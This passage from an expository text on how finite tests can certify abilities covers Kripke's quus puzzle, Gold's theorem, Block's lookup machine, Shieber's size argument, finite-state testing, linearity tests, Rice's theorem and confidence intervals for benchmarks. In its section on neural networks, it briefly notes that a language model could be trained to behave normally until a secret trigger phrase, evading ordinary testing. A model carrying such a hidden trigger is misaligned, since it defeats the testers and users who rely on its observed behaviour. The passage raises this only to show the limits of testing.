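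An examiner can avoid much of this. She marks Don's answers against a key, so the standard of correctness comes from her, and 456 is wrong whatever rule Don had in mind. She can also certify a bounded ability, such as reliably adding numbers of up to six digits with pencil and paper. Kripke's argument about finite creatures doesn't apply to that certificate, though the problem of untested sums remains. The argument matters when she wants to certify that Don has grasped addition itself.

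### Idealising the adder

A defender of dispositions can reply that Don would give the right sum if he had enough memory, patience and time. Linguists idealise in this way when they say that people can understand sentences of any length.

Kripke answered that nobody knows what Don would do with a hugely enlarged brain, and that he might go mad. We could stipulate that the enlarged Don carries on with the rule he follows now, but this gives the answer "plus" only if plus is already his rule. The same stipulation would make an enlarged Van answer 5. So choosing which of Don's features to improve and which to leave alone presupposes the rule that the idealisation was supposed to identify.

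The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Kripke asks too much, because physicists accept the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules took up no space. This is a good answer to the complaint about ignorance, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Physicists have a theory of gases that explains why they can ignore the size of the molecules. A defender of dispositions needs a comparable theory of Don that separates his way of adding from the limits on it without first assuming that he adds.

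### Masked dispositions

Charlie Martin and John Heil proposed in 1998 that Don has the disposition to give the right sum every time, and that finks and masks sometimes prevent him from showing it. Kripke's argument depends on the simple conditional analysis in both directions. Kripke infers from Don's failure to answer 466 that Don was not disposed to answer 466, and from his answering 456 that he was disposed to answer 456. Finks, masks and mimics make both inferences unsafe.

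Handfield and Bird agree that masking explains some mistakes. If a loud noise makes Don forget to carry, the noise masks his ability to add, and he was following the same rule throughout. But many mistakes come from the person. Handfield and Bird imagine Saul adding 187 and 23 in silence, with plenty of pencils, paper and coffee, and losing concentration anyway.

Some philosophers doubt that an object can keep a disposition while containing its own permanent mask. Joon is lactose intolerant, and sometimes mixes the enzyme lactase into a milky drink to avoid discomfort. The enzyme masks his intolerance without removing it. Jim's body makes lactase itself, and we would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, rather than that he is intolerant but has a built-in mask. By the same reasoning, a person whose own memory prevents them from ever adding twenty-digit numbers in their head is not disposed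 to do so.

Temporary masks may be different. Michael Fara suggests that someone who gets stomach aches from lemons still has that disposition while a glass of milk briefly protects them. Handfield and Bird are willing to grant this, and so to allow that Saul can still add when drunk, which agrees with Ryle's treatment of the drunk man who knows French. This concession doesn't cover limits on memory or lifespan, which are permanent. Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, accept permanent masks inside the object.

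Even if that is right, Handfield and Bird see a further difficulty. If Saul's forgetfulness leaves intact his disposition to answer 466, it also gives him a disposition to answer 456. He then has one disposition that fits plus and another that fits some deviant rule. Handfield and Bird use the term *privileging problem* for the task of explaining why only one of these dispositions fixes his rule.

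One possible solution is to compare Saul to a pocket calculator. The calculator's display and memory hold only ten digits, but its processor carries out a procedure that would work on longer numbers. We could say that the processor has the disposition to add, and that the display and memory only limit it. Perhaps some part of Saul's nervous system is like the processor.

Handfield and Bird raise several objections to the masking reply. Any part of Saul's brain will decay within 200 years, so it contains a permanent mask of its own. A processor without memory may be able to add only two digits and a carried 1, which is not yet adding long numbers. We also need a reason to single out the processor alone rather than the processor and memory together. For a calculator, the manufacturer's specification supplies one, but nobody wrote a specification for Saul. Handfield and Bird think that neuropsychology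 or evolutionary history might eventually supply a reason, so they conclude only that the masking reply is incomplete.

### Gold's theorem

The rivals to plus would be less troublesome if some method of guessing were sure to reach the right rule eventually. E. Mark Gold studied when such methods exist in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold's terms have exact meanings:

- A *language* is a set of strings of symbols from a finite alphabet.
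- A *text* for a language is an endless list that contains each of its strings at least once, in any order, and contains no other strings.
- A *learner* is a method that names a language after each new string.
- A learner *identifies a language in the limit* if, on every text for that language, its guesses are all the same and all correct from some point on.
- A learner identifies a *class* of languages if it identifies every language in the class.

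Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. For each learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails.

Suppose a learner did identify such a class, and let the strings of the infinite language L be s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. We show the learner s₁ repeatedly until it guesses {s₁}, which it must eventually do because the sequence could be a text for {s₁}. We then show it s₂ repeatedly until it guesses {s₁, s₂}, which it must do for the same reason, and continue in the same way with s₃ and the rest. The resulting sequence contains every string in L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner changes its guess infinitely many times, so it never settles on L, which contradicts the assumption.

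The difficulty is that if a learner guesses a language that is too large, no string in the text will ever contradict it, whereas a later string will reveal a guess that is too small.

Negative examples remove this difficulty. Gold used the term *informant* for a source that also states which strings are *not* in the language. Suppose we can put the languages of a class in a numbered list and work out which strings each one contains. A learner can then always guess the first language on the list that fits everything so far. Each wrong language before the right one disagrees with it about some string, and the informant eventually states whether that string is in the language. The learner therefore reaches the right language after finitely many errors and stays there.

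A learner can also succeed without negative examples if the class of languages is narrower. If the class contains only the finite languages, the learner can guess the set of strings it has seen so far. If the class contains finitely many languages, even infinite ones, a text eventually rules out every rival that leaves out part of the right language. The remaining rivals all contain the right language, so the learner can choose the smallest language that still fits.

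Johnson (2004) discusses a well-known use of the theorem in cognitive science. Children seem to learn a language without anyone reliably telling them which sentences are ungrammatical, so some researchers argue that they must have an innate, language-specific ability that keeps them from overgeneralizing. The theorem shows only that a learner with nothing but positive examples needs a class narrower than the one Gold described, not that the restriction must be innate or specific to language.

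The theorem applies to test records that contain only successes. Suppose one hypothesis is that a speaker can follow French sentences of any length, and the others are that she can follow only sentences of up to one word, two words, three words and so on. These limits define only some of the finite languages, but the same proof works for them. No method of guessing from successes alone is sure to settle on the right hypothesis. An examination is more informative because it also records failures.

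The theorem doesn't directly apply to Don and Van. A record of sums pairs each question with one answer, so "68 + 57 = 125" also excludes "68 + 57 = 5". If the only candidates are plus and versions of quus, a tester could guess plus until someone answers 5 to a large sum, then switch to the version of quus with the right threshold. This method always reaches the right candidate in the limit.

But identification in the limit is weaker than certification. If Don means plus, the tester's guess is right from the beginning, yet the answers never show that it is final, because the next sum could always be the one that gets a 5.

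### A machine that looks up its replies

Two systems can also give the same answer to every possible test question and still work differently, as Evans's two speakers did. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour. He was criticising a definition based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

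Block first strengthened the definition so that it no longer depends on a judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced. It now defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually makes. "Capacity" allows for intelligent people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

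The counterexample is a machine that holds conversations of up to an hour. People can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in that time. A large team of programmers lists every string that forms a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
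2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its next sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its next sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is over.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge could type, so it satisfies the definition. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

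If we accept Block's judgement that the machine is unintelligent, this refutes the claim that the capacity for sensible conversation is, by definition, enough for intelligence, since one logically possible exception is sufficient. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. Block accepts that Martians with mental processes quite different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that at least one kind of processing is too simple to count.

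A certificate saying only that the machine can converse sensibly for an hour would be true, so the example is also no objection to certifying the behaviour itself. But it would be a mistake to infer that the machine works out its replies, or that it can continue for a second hour. Like Van, the machine has a limit, though on the length of the conversation instead of the size of the numbers.

One objection is that people could converse indefinitely if we ignored death, boredom and limited memory, whereas the machine could not. Block accepts that this is probably true, but replies that ignoring those limits requires a theory of the mind. We would have to describe language-processing mechanisms that could work with unlimited memory, and these might turn out to be inseparable from memory itself. A definition that mentions such mechanisms is no longer about behaviour alone. Anyone who claims that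 Don can add very large numbers faces the same difficulty.

### Shieber's size argument

Block's machine would have to be very large. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test might use 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He considered the machine's size irrelevant to a definition, which has to cover whatever is logically possible. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible but asks what a judge may conclude about machines that could physically exist.

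Shieber's argument has two steps. The first goes from a sample of conversations to the whole range. Suppose we say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A judge draws k conversations at random, and the machine does well in more than three quarters of them. For a machine without the general capacity, the probability of such a result is less than

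e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 when k is 100, and about 1 in 10²⁷ when k is 1,000. The calculation assumes that the judge draws conversations independently, and with equal probability, from all the possible ones. Real judges don't do this, though Shieber notes that choosing questions in the light of earlier replies can in theory reduce the error further.

The second step concerns storage. A table with a reply for every conversation of n bits needs room for about 2ⁿ entries. Covering only half the conversations hardly helps, since half of 2ⁿ is still 2ⁿ⁻¹. To find the largest n that could fit in the universe, Shieber assumes one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across:

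10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre × 10⁷⁹ cubic metres = 10¹⁸⁴ bits

Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. The longest conversation the table could cover is then about log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so this is about 670 characters or 140 words, less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

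Block suggested that if matter is infinitely divisible, the table might fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. This limit lowers the estimate of the universe's storage capacity to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds the time that signals take to travel. A reply stored billions of light years away is no use in a conversation that lasts half a minute. The calculations that accompany the article give these limits for spoken conversation at 200 words a minute:

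| Store | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but signals must reach the store and return in time | 26.9 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, including travel time | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The limits differ so little because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. Once we account for travel time, the size of the universe no longer matters, because its distant parts couldn't contribute in time.

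Shieber concludes that memorising machines do not undermine the Turing Test. This seems right about complete tables, for tests of a few minutes on unrestricted topics. A machine that passes many such tests must produce at least some of its replies by other means, so in this case its behaviour is evidence about what happens inside it.

The claim is limited, however. Block had already suggested a hybrid machine with a small store of conversations and a set of tricks, some taken from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father". Such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation, and it need not be impossibly large. Shieber also describes a six-line program that takes two Turing Tests at once and relays each judge's messages to the other. It needs almost no storage and has no conversational ability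 of its own. Shieber accepts that the size argument answers only Block's objection, and that another argument might still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

The size argument also works only if the range of possible questions is enormous, because a table of answers to a few thousand published benchmark questions would fit easily on a memory card.

### Testing a pocket calculator

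These arguments apply to an ordinary test of whether a pocket calculator can add. Suppose the calculator accepts any two whole numbers below ten billion and can display an eleven-digit answer. There are 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible sums, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. A tester instead draws 1,000 sums at random, and the calculator gets them all right.

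This test rules out quus with a threshold of 57 almost completely, because only about 3 in 10¹⁷ of the possible sums have both numbers below 57. It doesn't rule out rarer errors. A calculator that was wrong about one sum in a million would still have a 99.9% chance of passing.

From this result, the tester can also be confident that the calculator works out most of its answers instead of looking them up. Each stored answer would take about 35 bits, so a table of only half the sums would need about 1.75 × 10²¹ bits. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it would fill 1,750 cubic metres. Compressing the table would save space only by replacing stored answers with calculation.

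A program for quaddition, however, needs almost no more space than one for addition. One extra line could make the calculator answer 5 to one particular sum and add correctly everywhere else. To rule that out, the tester would have to inspect the program or have some other reason to believe there is no such line.

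## Assumptions under which a finite test set is enough

A tester can rule out an extra line without opening the calculator if there are few enough sums to try them all. There are 90 whole numbers from 10 to 99, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs to add. If the tester runs all 8,100 sums and every answer is right, there are no untested sums left that could be wrong.

Even this conclusion assumes that the calculator gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a sum, including in other conditions, such as when the battery runs low. Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that checking every input verifies only the particular program tested, which may still go wrong on faulty hardware.

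A language model that accepts inputs up to some maximum length also has finitely many possible inputs. These models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs exactly ten tokens long is

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs, and ten tokens is only a short sentence. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³³ years, and the tester would also have to decide what counts as a good reply to each one. For any ability with many more possible inputs than two-digit addition, a tester therefore needs an assumption that connects the untested cases to the tested ones.

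### Points on a curve

Polynomials are the simplest example. A polynomial in x is a sum of multiples of powers of x, such as x² + x + 1, and its degree is the highest power that appears. If a tester knows that a function is a polynomial of degree at most d, the function's values at any d + 1 different points determine all its other values. Suppose two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d that equals zero at those points. But a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d equals zero at no more than d points, so the difference must be zero everywhere and the two polynomials are the same.

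For example, suppose a device returns 1, 3 and 7 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If it computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, that polynomial must be x² + x + 1, and the device will return 13 for 3 and 10,101 for 100. If the degree could be 3, then every function of the form

x² + x + 1 + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

also fits, because the last term is zero at all three inputs. With c = 1, the device would return 19 for the input 3. A tester who tries 3 and gets 13 has ruled out every cubic except c = 0, but polynomials of degree 4 still fit. More points can refute an assumption about the degree, but no number of them can prove it.

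If the tester knew that Don's answers followed a formula a + bx + cy, three sums would be enough to certify that he means plus by "plus". His answer to 0 + 0 gives a = 0, and his answers to 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 then give b = 1 and c = 1. Van, who means quus, gives the same three answers. Only the assumption excludes him, because quus does not have the form a + bx + cy. As with Gold's theorem, success depends on narrowing the candidates in advance.

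Sometimes there is good evidence for such an assumption. Given Coulomb's law, physicists can work out a particle's charge from one measurement of the force on it, and then calculate the force that any other charge would exert on it at any distance. They have tested the law on many other particles, so they do not have to establish it again for this one.

### Machines with a known number of states

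Many devices respond differently to the same input depending on what happened earlier. A *finite-state machine* is a model of such a device. It has finitely many internal states, and its current state and the latest input together determine both its output and its next state. Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile:

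| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked (initial state) | no response; becomes unlocked | bar is locked; stays locked |
| Unlocked | no response; stays unlocked | bar is free; becomes locked |

A tester cannot see the states, but can insert coins, push the bar and note the responses. Suppose the tester can also reset the turnstile to its initial state before each test. The tests "push", "coin, coin" and "coin, push" cover all four entries in the table, but they can still miss a fault. Soucha describes a faulty turnstile that locks again when it receives a second coin. It passes all three tests because the tester never pushes the bar after the second coin.

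Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a method that also checks which state each input leads to. It is now known as the W-method, and M. P. Vasilevskii found it independently. For the turnstile, it works as follows:

1. Find inputs that tell the states apart. One push is enough, since the bar is locked in one state and free in the other.
2. Find sequences that reach each state and then exercise each entry in the table. These are the empty sequence, "coin", "push", "coin, coin" and "coin, push".
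3. Follow each sequence from step 2 with a push.

Some of the resulting tests are just the beginnings of others. Dropping those leaves three:

- push, push (correct responses: locked, locked)
- coin, push, push (none, free, locked)
- coin, coin, push (none, none, free)

The turnstile that locks on a second coin fails the last of these tests, and every faulty turnstile with at most two states fails at least one. A machine that passes them all is locked at the start and free after one coin, so those are two different states, and by assumption it has no others. The last push in each test then shows which state the machine has reached, and together the tests cover every entry in the table.

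The argument fails if the machine has a third state. Soucha's example is a turnstile that counts a second coin and then lets two people through. It passes all three tests. To expose the fault, the tester must try "coin, coin, push, push", where the bar should be locked on the second push but is free.

To allow for k extra states, the W-method inserts every possible sequence of up to k inputs before the final push. For the turnstile, this gives 3 × 2ᵏ tests:

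| Extra states allowed | Number of tests | Inputs in the longest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 13 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 | 23 |
| 30 | 3,221,225,472 | 33 |

The turnstile has only two inputs. For a machine with 18, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by about 18.

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) notes that a cleverer method cannot avoid this exponential growth. The growth is unavoidable because extra states can work like a combination lock. Suppose a turnstile behaves perfectly unless someone enters one particular sequence of twenty coins and pushes, after which it opens for free. There are 2²⁰ such sequences, about a million, and a tester who skips any of them may miss the one that reveals the fault. Edward Moore, who began the study of this kind of testing in 1956, used combination locks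 as an example.

No finite set of tests is enough if the tester drops the bound on the number of states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short proof. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine that behaves correctly for N inputs and differently from then on will pass every test. For example, a turnstile that works properly for its first 13 inputs and then stays locked until someone resets it would pass all 3,072 tests in the table, much as quus agrees with addition in every case already computed.

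So the guarantee depends on whether the bound is justified. Chow was checking designs on paper, and the bound was on the number of states in a correct design. Chow wrote that "human judgment must be used" to estimate this number, usually based on the design being checked. In three trials, Chow assumed that the correct design had no more states than the one being checked. A design for a graphics command language, with 7 states and 18 inputs, needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A module of a process control system, with 5 states and 4 inputs, needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that simpler ways of covering the design could have missed.

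The third design, from telephone switching, had 23 states and 7 on-off variables, so counting every combination separately would give up to 23 × 2⁷ = 2,944 states. Chow split the design into modules and simplified the larger one to 11 states and 5 inputs, which needed 135 tests. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional on-off variable in a program can double the number of states, so it is usually unreasonable to assume that a black box has only a few extra states.

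Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They assume that each state of the machine is within k inputs of a state that the tester reaches by a known route, and they prove that the W-method's tests are also complete under this assumption. For the turnstile, the known routes are "do nothing" and "insert a coin". The six tests for k = 1 therefore cover turnstiles with up to five states, as long as each state can be reached from the end of a known route with at most one further input. The 3,072 tests for k = 10 cover turnstiles with up to 3,071 states, as long as at most ten further inputs are needed. This is a large improvement for faults close to ordinary use, but the tests still miss combination locks with long codes and the turnstile that counts to 13.

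### Checking answers against each other

With polynomials and turnstiles, the tester had to assume that the system belonged to a limited class. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, introduced a test that needs no such assumption, in return for a weaker conclusion. It checks whether a function is *linear*, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. Each round has three steps:

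1. Pick x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Find f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and otherwise reject.

O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves a precise guarantee for functions that turn a string of n bits into a single bit. Here, addition works bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are then the ones that look at a fixed set of positions and say whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. The guarantee is:

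If f passes a round with probability at least 1 − ε, then some linear function agrees with f on at least a proportion 1 − ε of all inputs.

Suppose the strings are 50 bits long, so there are about 10¹⁵ of them, and every linear function disagrees with f on more than 1% of them. Then f passes each round with probability below 0.99, and passes 1,000 rounds in a row with probability below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Those rounds require only 3,000 answers, and would require the same number if the strings were a million bits long.

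The conclusion covers most inputs, but not all. If f is linear except at a single 50-bit string, a round can detect this only if x, y or x + y is that string, which has a probability of at most about 3 in 10¹⁵. The test would therefore almost certainly miss the error. The guarantee also applies only to uniformly random inputs. If people mostly use a small group of inputs, f could be wrong on all of them and still pass.

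The test also works for other kinds of arithmetic, including clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. *Stability of approximate group actions* (2020) gives a bound for functions between any two finite groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves in some ways like addition. If f disagrees with every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, with ε at most 1/3, each round rejects f with probability at least ε/2. This bound is half the one in O'Donnell's theorem, so a tester needs about twice as many rounds.

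A moderate pass rate shows much less. *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025) describes functions that pass the test with probability 7/9 but agree with any given linear function on very few inputs. One of them divides a number by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Applying it to two numbers and adding the results gives the same answer as applying it to their sum, unless both quotients round up or both round down, which happens in 2 cases out of 9. If inputs wrap around at 243 and outputs at 81, every linear function agrees with this one on at most 3 of the 243 inputs.

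A function can also be linear and still be the wrong one. Warmbrand discusses programs meant to find the remainder when x is divided by some number R. A program that always answers 0 passes every round of the linearity test, since 0 + 0 = 0. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore add a *neighbour test*, which checks that the answer for z + 1 is one more than the answer for z, wrapping around at R. The program that always answers 0 fails this test every time. Neither test requires the tester to know the right answers, which is useful because checking a program against another program is unreliable if both programmers made the same mistake.

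For multiplication, each round picks random x₁, x₂ and y and checks that

x₁ × y + x₂ × y = (x₁ + x₂) × y

with an adjustment if x₁ + x₂ is too long for the program. Warmbrand gives the number of rounds as 1,152 × ln(2/β), where β is the risk of error the tester will accept. The tester fails the program if more than 1 round in 144 goes wrong. A program that is wrong on at most 1 input in 864 then passes with probability at least 1 − β, and a program that is wrong on at least 1 in 16 fails with probability at least 1 − β. With β = 0.01, this takes about 6,100 rounds, whatever the length of the numbers. For programs in between, the test guarantees neither result.

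A program that is right on most inputs can also help to find the right answer for any given input, including one it gets wrong. Suppose a multiplying program gives a wrong answer to 68 × 57 but is right nearly everywhere else. We can split 68 into 41 + 27, ask for 41 × 57 = 2,337 and 27 × 57 = 1,539, and add the results to get 3,876. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld make the splits at random in clock arithmetic, so that each part by itself is a uniformly random number, and take the most common answer from many splits. O'Donnell proves that if f agrees with a linear function on all but a proportion ε of inputs, one random split gives that function's value at any chosen input with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1%, each split is right at least 98% of the time, even for an input that f gets wrong. This guarantee for every input applies only to the corrected procedure, since the original program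 still gets 68 × 57 wrong.

### Proof instead of testing

A finite test set can also be enough if an inspector can read the program. Suppose the inspector finds that the calculator adds one column at a time, from right to left. In each column, it takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, writes down one digit and passes on a new carry. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and the inspector can check them all. If all 200 are correct and the calculator uses the same routine in every column, its sums will be correct however many columns there are, because the rightmost column is correct and each correct column passes the correct carry to the next.

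These 200 checks cover infinitely many sums because the inspector knows that every column uses the same routine. A list of answers could not have established this. An inspector reading the program would also see any extra line of code.

No method can do this for every program. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, such as "adds correctly". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

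To prove this for addition, suppose an algorithm, Check, could determine whether any given program adds correctly. Take any program Q, and write a new program that receives two numbers, runs Q, and adds the numbers if Q finishes. The new program adds correctly if and only if Q finishes. Check could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

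The theorem rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs (such as the column-by-column adder), a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or a method for a restricted class of programs. Chow noted a similar obstacle, that the general problem of choosing reliable tests is unsolvable, and restricted his method to finite-state machines.

In *formal verification*, people write a proof that a program satisfies an exact specification, and a computer checks each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists some landmarks. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Rocq to check the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. His proof was about 60,000 lines long. CompCert (also 2005) is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

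The main drawback of proving programs correct has been the labour. Warmbrand wrote in 2003 that a proof of correctness is nearly always far more complex than the program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to reduce this labour, because language models can write the proofs. It does no harm if they sometimes write nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so little else has to be trusted.

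Such a proof covers only what its specification states. Suppose a language model proves that programs built from some software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers every input in that range, whereas the calculator's tests left nearly all sums unchecked. But it does not cover larger inputs, and it rules out only memory errors, so a program could still give wrong answers.

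The proof is about the library, and it would be just as valid if the model had found it by luck. It shows that the model succeeded once, but whether the model could verify another library has not been tested.

### People and neural networks

Hardly any of these assumptions are known to hold for a person. An examiner can't reset a candidate between questions. The candidate may get tired, or learn from one question how to answer the next, whereas the W-method requires the machine to stay the same throughout the test. Even the linearity test, the least demanding of these methods, would be impractical. Its 6,100 rounds involve more than 18,000 multiplications, and doing them all would change how the person calculates.

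Language models fit these assumptions better in some respects. Their parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains them, and starting a new conversation without stored memories works much like a reset. The operator can remove most of the randomness by having the model always choose the most probable next token, although small differences in hardware rounding can still change an answer.

The number of states is a greater problem. If we treat a language model as a finite-state machine, we can take its state to be the text it has read so far. The number of states is then bounded, but the bound is about 10⁵⁰ for only ten tokens, so the W-method would be no better than trying every input. Vaandrager and Melse's assumption may also fail, because someone could train a model to behave normally until it reads a particular phrase, which would make it a combination lock. A tester who has never seen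 the phrase cannot rule it out from ordinary replies.

Nobody knows of a short formula, such as a low-degree polynomial, that gives a language model's replies. The network itself is a formula, but a very long one. Two points are enough to fix a straight line because it has only two parameters, while the smallest language model that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested has about 1.5 billion. A model's developer knows all its parameters and can compute any reply, but has to run the model to do so.

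A tester can meet the conditions of the linearity test if the ability is multiplication. The test requires a model that answers each question the same way every time, regardless of earlier questions, and numbers drawn uniformly at random, both of which the tester can control. A model that passes can multiply most pairs of numbers of the chosen length, and the tester can conclude this without any theory of how the model multiplies.

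No comparable equation relates the correct replies for different questions in French. An examiner could ask one question in two wordings and compare the replies, but a candidate who says *oui* to everything would be consistent, like the program that always answers 0.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proof when a model has a limited input and always stops after a limited number of steps, since someone could in principle check every case. Proving that a model knows French would require an exact statement of what to prove, which we don't have. Even for arithmetic, a practical proof would need a structure inside the network that does the job of the calculator's column routine. The shared units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found are a step in that direction, but they give only some reason to expect success on similar sentences, whereas the inspector could say exactly what the calculator would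 answer.

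## What a sample of test results says about untested cases

A tester who knows nothing about how a system works can still estimate how often it fails by choosing test cases at random. The pocket calculator's tester did this with 1,000 sums, and a calculator that failed on one sum in a hundred would almost certainly have got at least one of them wrong.

Such a test supports a claim about the proportion of cases in which the system succeeds, but doesn't identify the cases in which it fails. As with the student and the cook, the proportion depends on how the tester weights the cases.

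### A run without failures

Let p be the *failure rate*, the probability that the system fails on a case drawn from the test distribution. The system then succeeds on n independently drawn cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long run of successes becomes. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough cases to make this probability at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

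A system that fails on 1% of cases or more would pass 299 randomly chosen tests in a row less than 5% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. In this sense, 299 successes with no failures support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A run of 298 is just too short, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is about 0.05004. In general, n successes with no failures support a failure rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

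| Successes in a row | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | below 7.3% |
| 299 | below 1% |
| 1,000 | below 0.3% |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% |
| about 3 million | below one in a million |

These numbers don't depend on how many possible cases there are or on how the system works. The W-method required a limit on the turnstile's hidden states, but this bound holds for any number of them. The bound is a weaker guarantee, though, because a calculator with an extra line of code that makes it get one sum wrong would almost certainly pass all of these tests.

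The 95% describes how the test performs over many uses, not the probability that a system that passes is good. Suppose a factory submits 1,000 calculators, of which 10 never fail and 990 fail on exactly 1% of sums. All 10 good ones will pass 299 tests, and so will about 49 of the others (0.0495 × 990). So most of the calculators that pass fail on 1% of sums.

The tester needs an assumption about how common good systems are to state the probability that a particular system is good. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before testing, 298 successes with no failures make it 95% probable that the rate is below 1%. The factory's tester would be wrong to assume that every rate is equally likely.

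The tester must also fix the number of tests in advance. If a calculator that gets 1% of sums wrong is given a fresh set of 299 after each failed attempt, it has about an even chance of getting all 299 right within 14 attempts. A tester can plan from the start to allow one wrong answer, but then needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support the same claim.

### Ninety-five successes out of a hundred

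Most systems fail some of their tests. Suppose one succeeds on 95 of 100 random cases. If its true success rate is q, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(100, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases succeed. The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval runs between two values of q. At the lower one, 95 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. At the upper one, 95 or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving for these gives an interval from 88.7% to 98.4%.

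A more common method treats the score as following a bell curve:

0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100)

If a system passes 95 of 100 tests, the bell-curve approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 90.7% to 99.3% for its success rate. The exact interval starts lower, at 88.7%. If a certificate requires a success rate of at least 90%, the system would therefore qualify under the bell-curve interval but not under the exact one. With 100 successes out of 100, the bell-curve interval is the single point 100%, while the exact interval runs from 96.4% to 100%.

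Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated results with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which here runs from 88.8% to 97.8%.

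Small tests are common because expert questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. Adding questions narrows the interval slowly. With 950 successes out of 1,000, the exact interval is 93.5% to 96.3%, which is only about three and a half times narrower than the interval for 100 questions.

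### What the guarantee assumes

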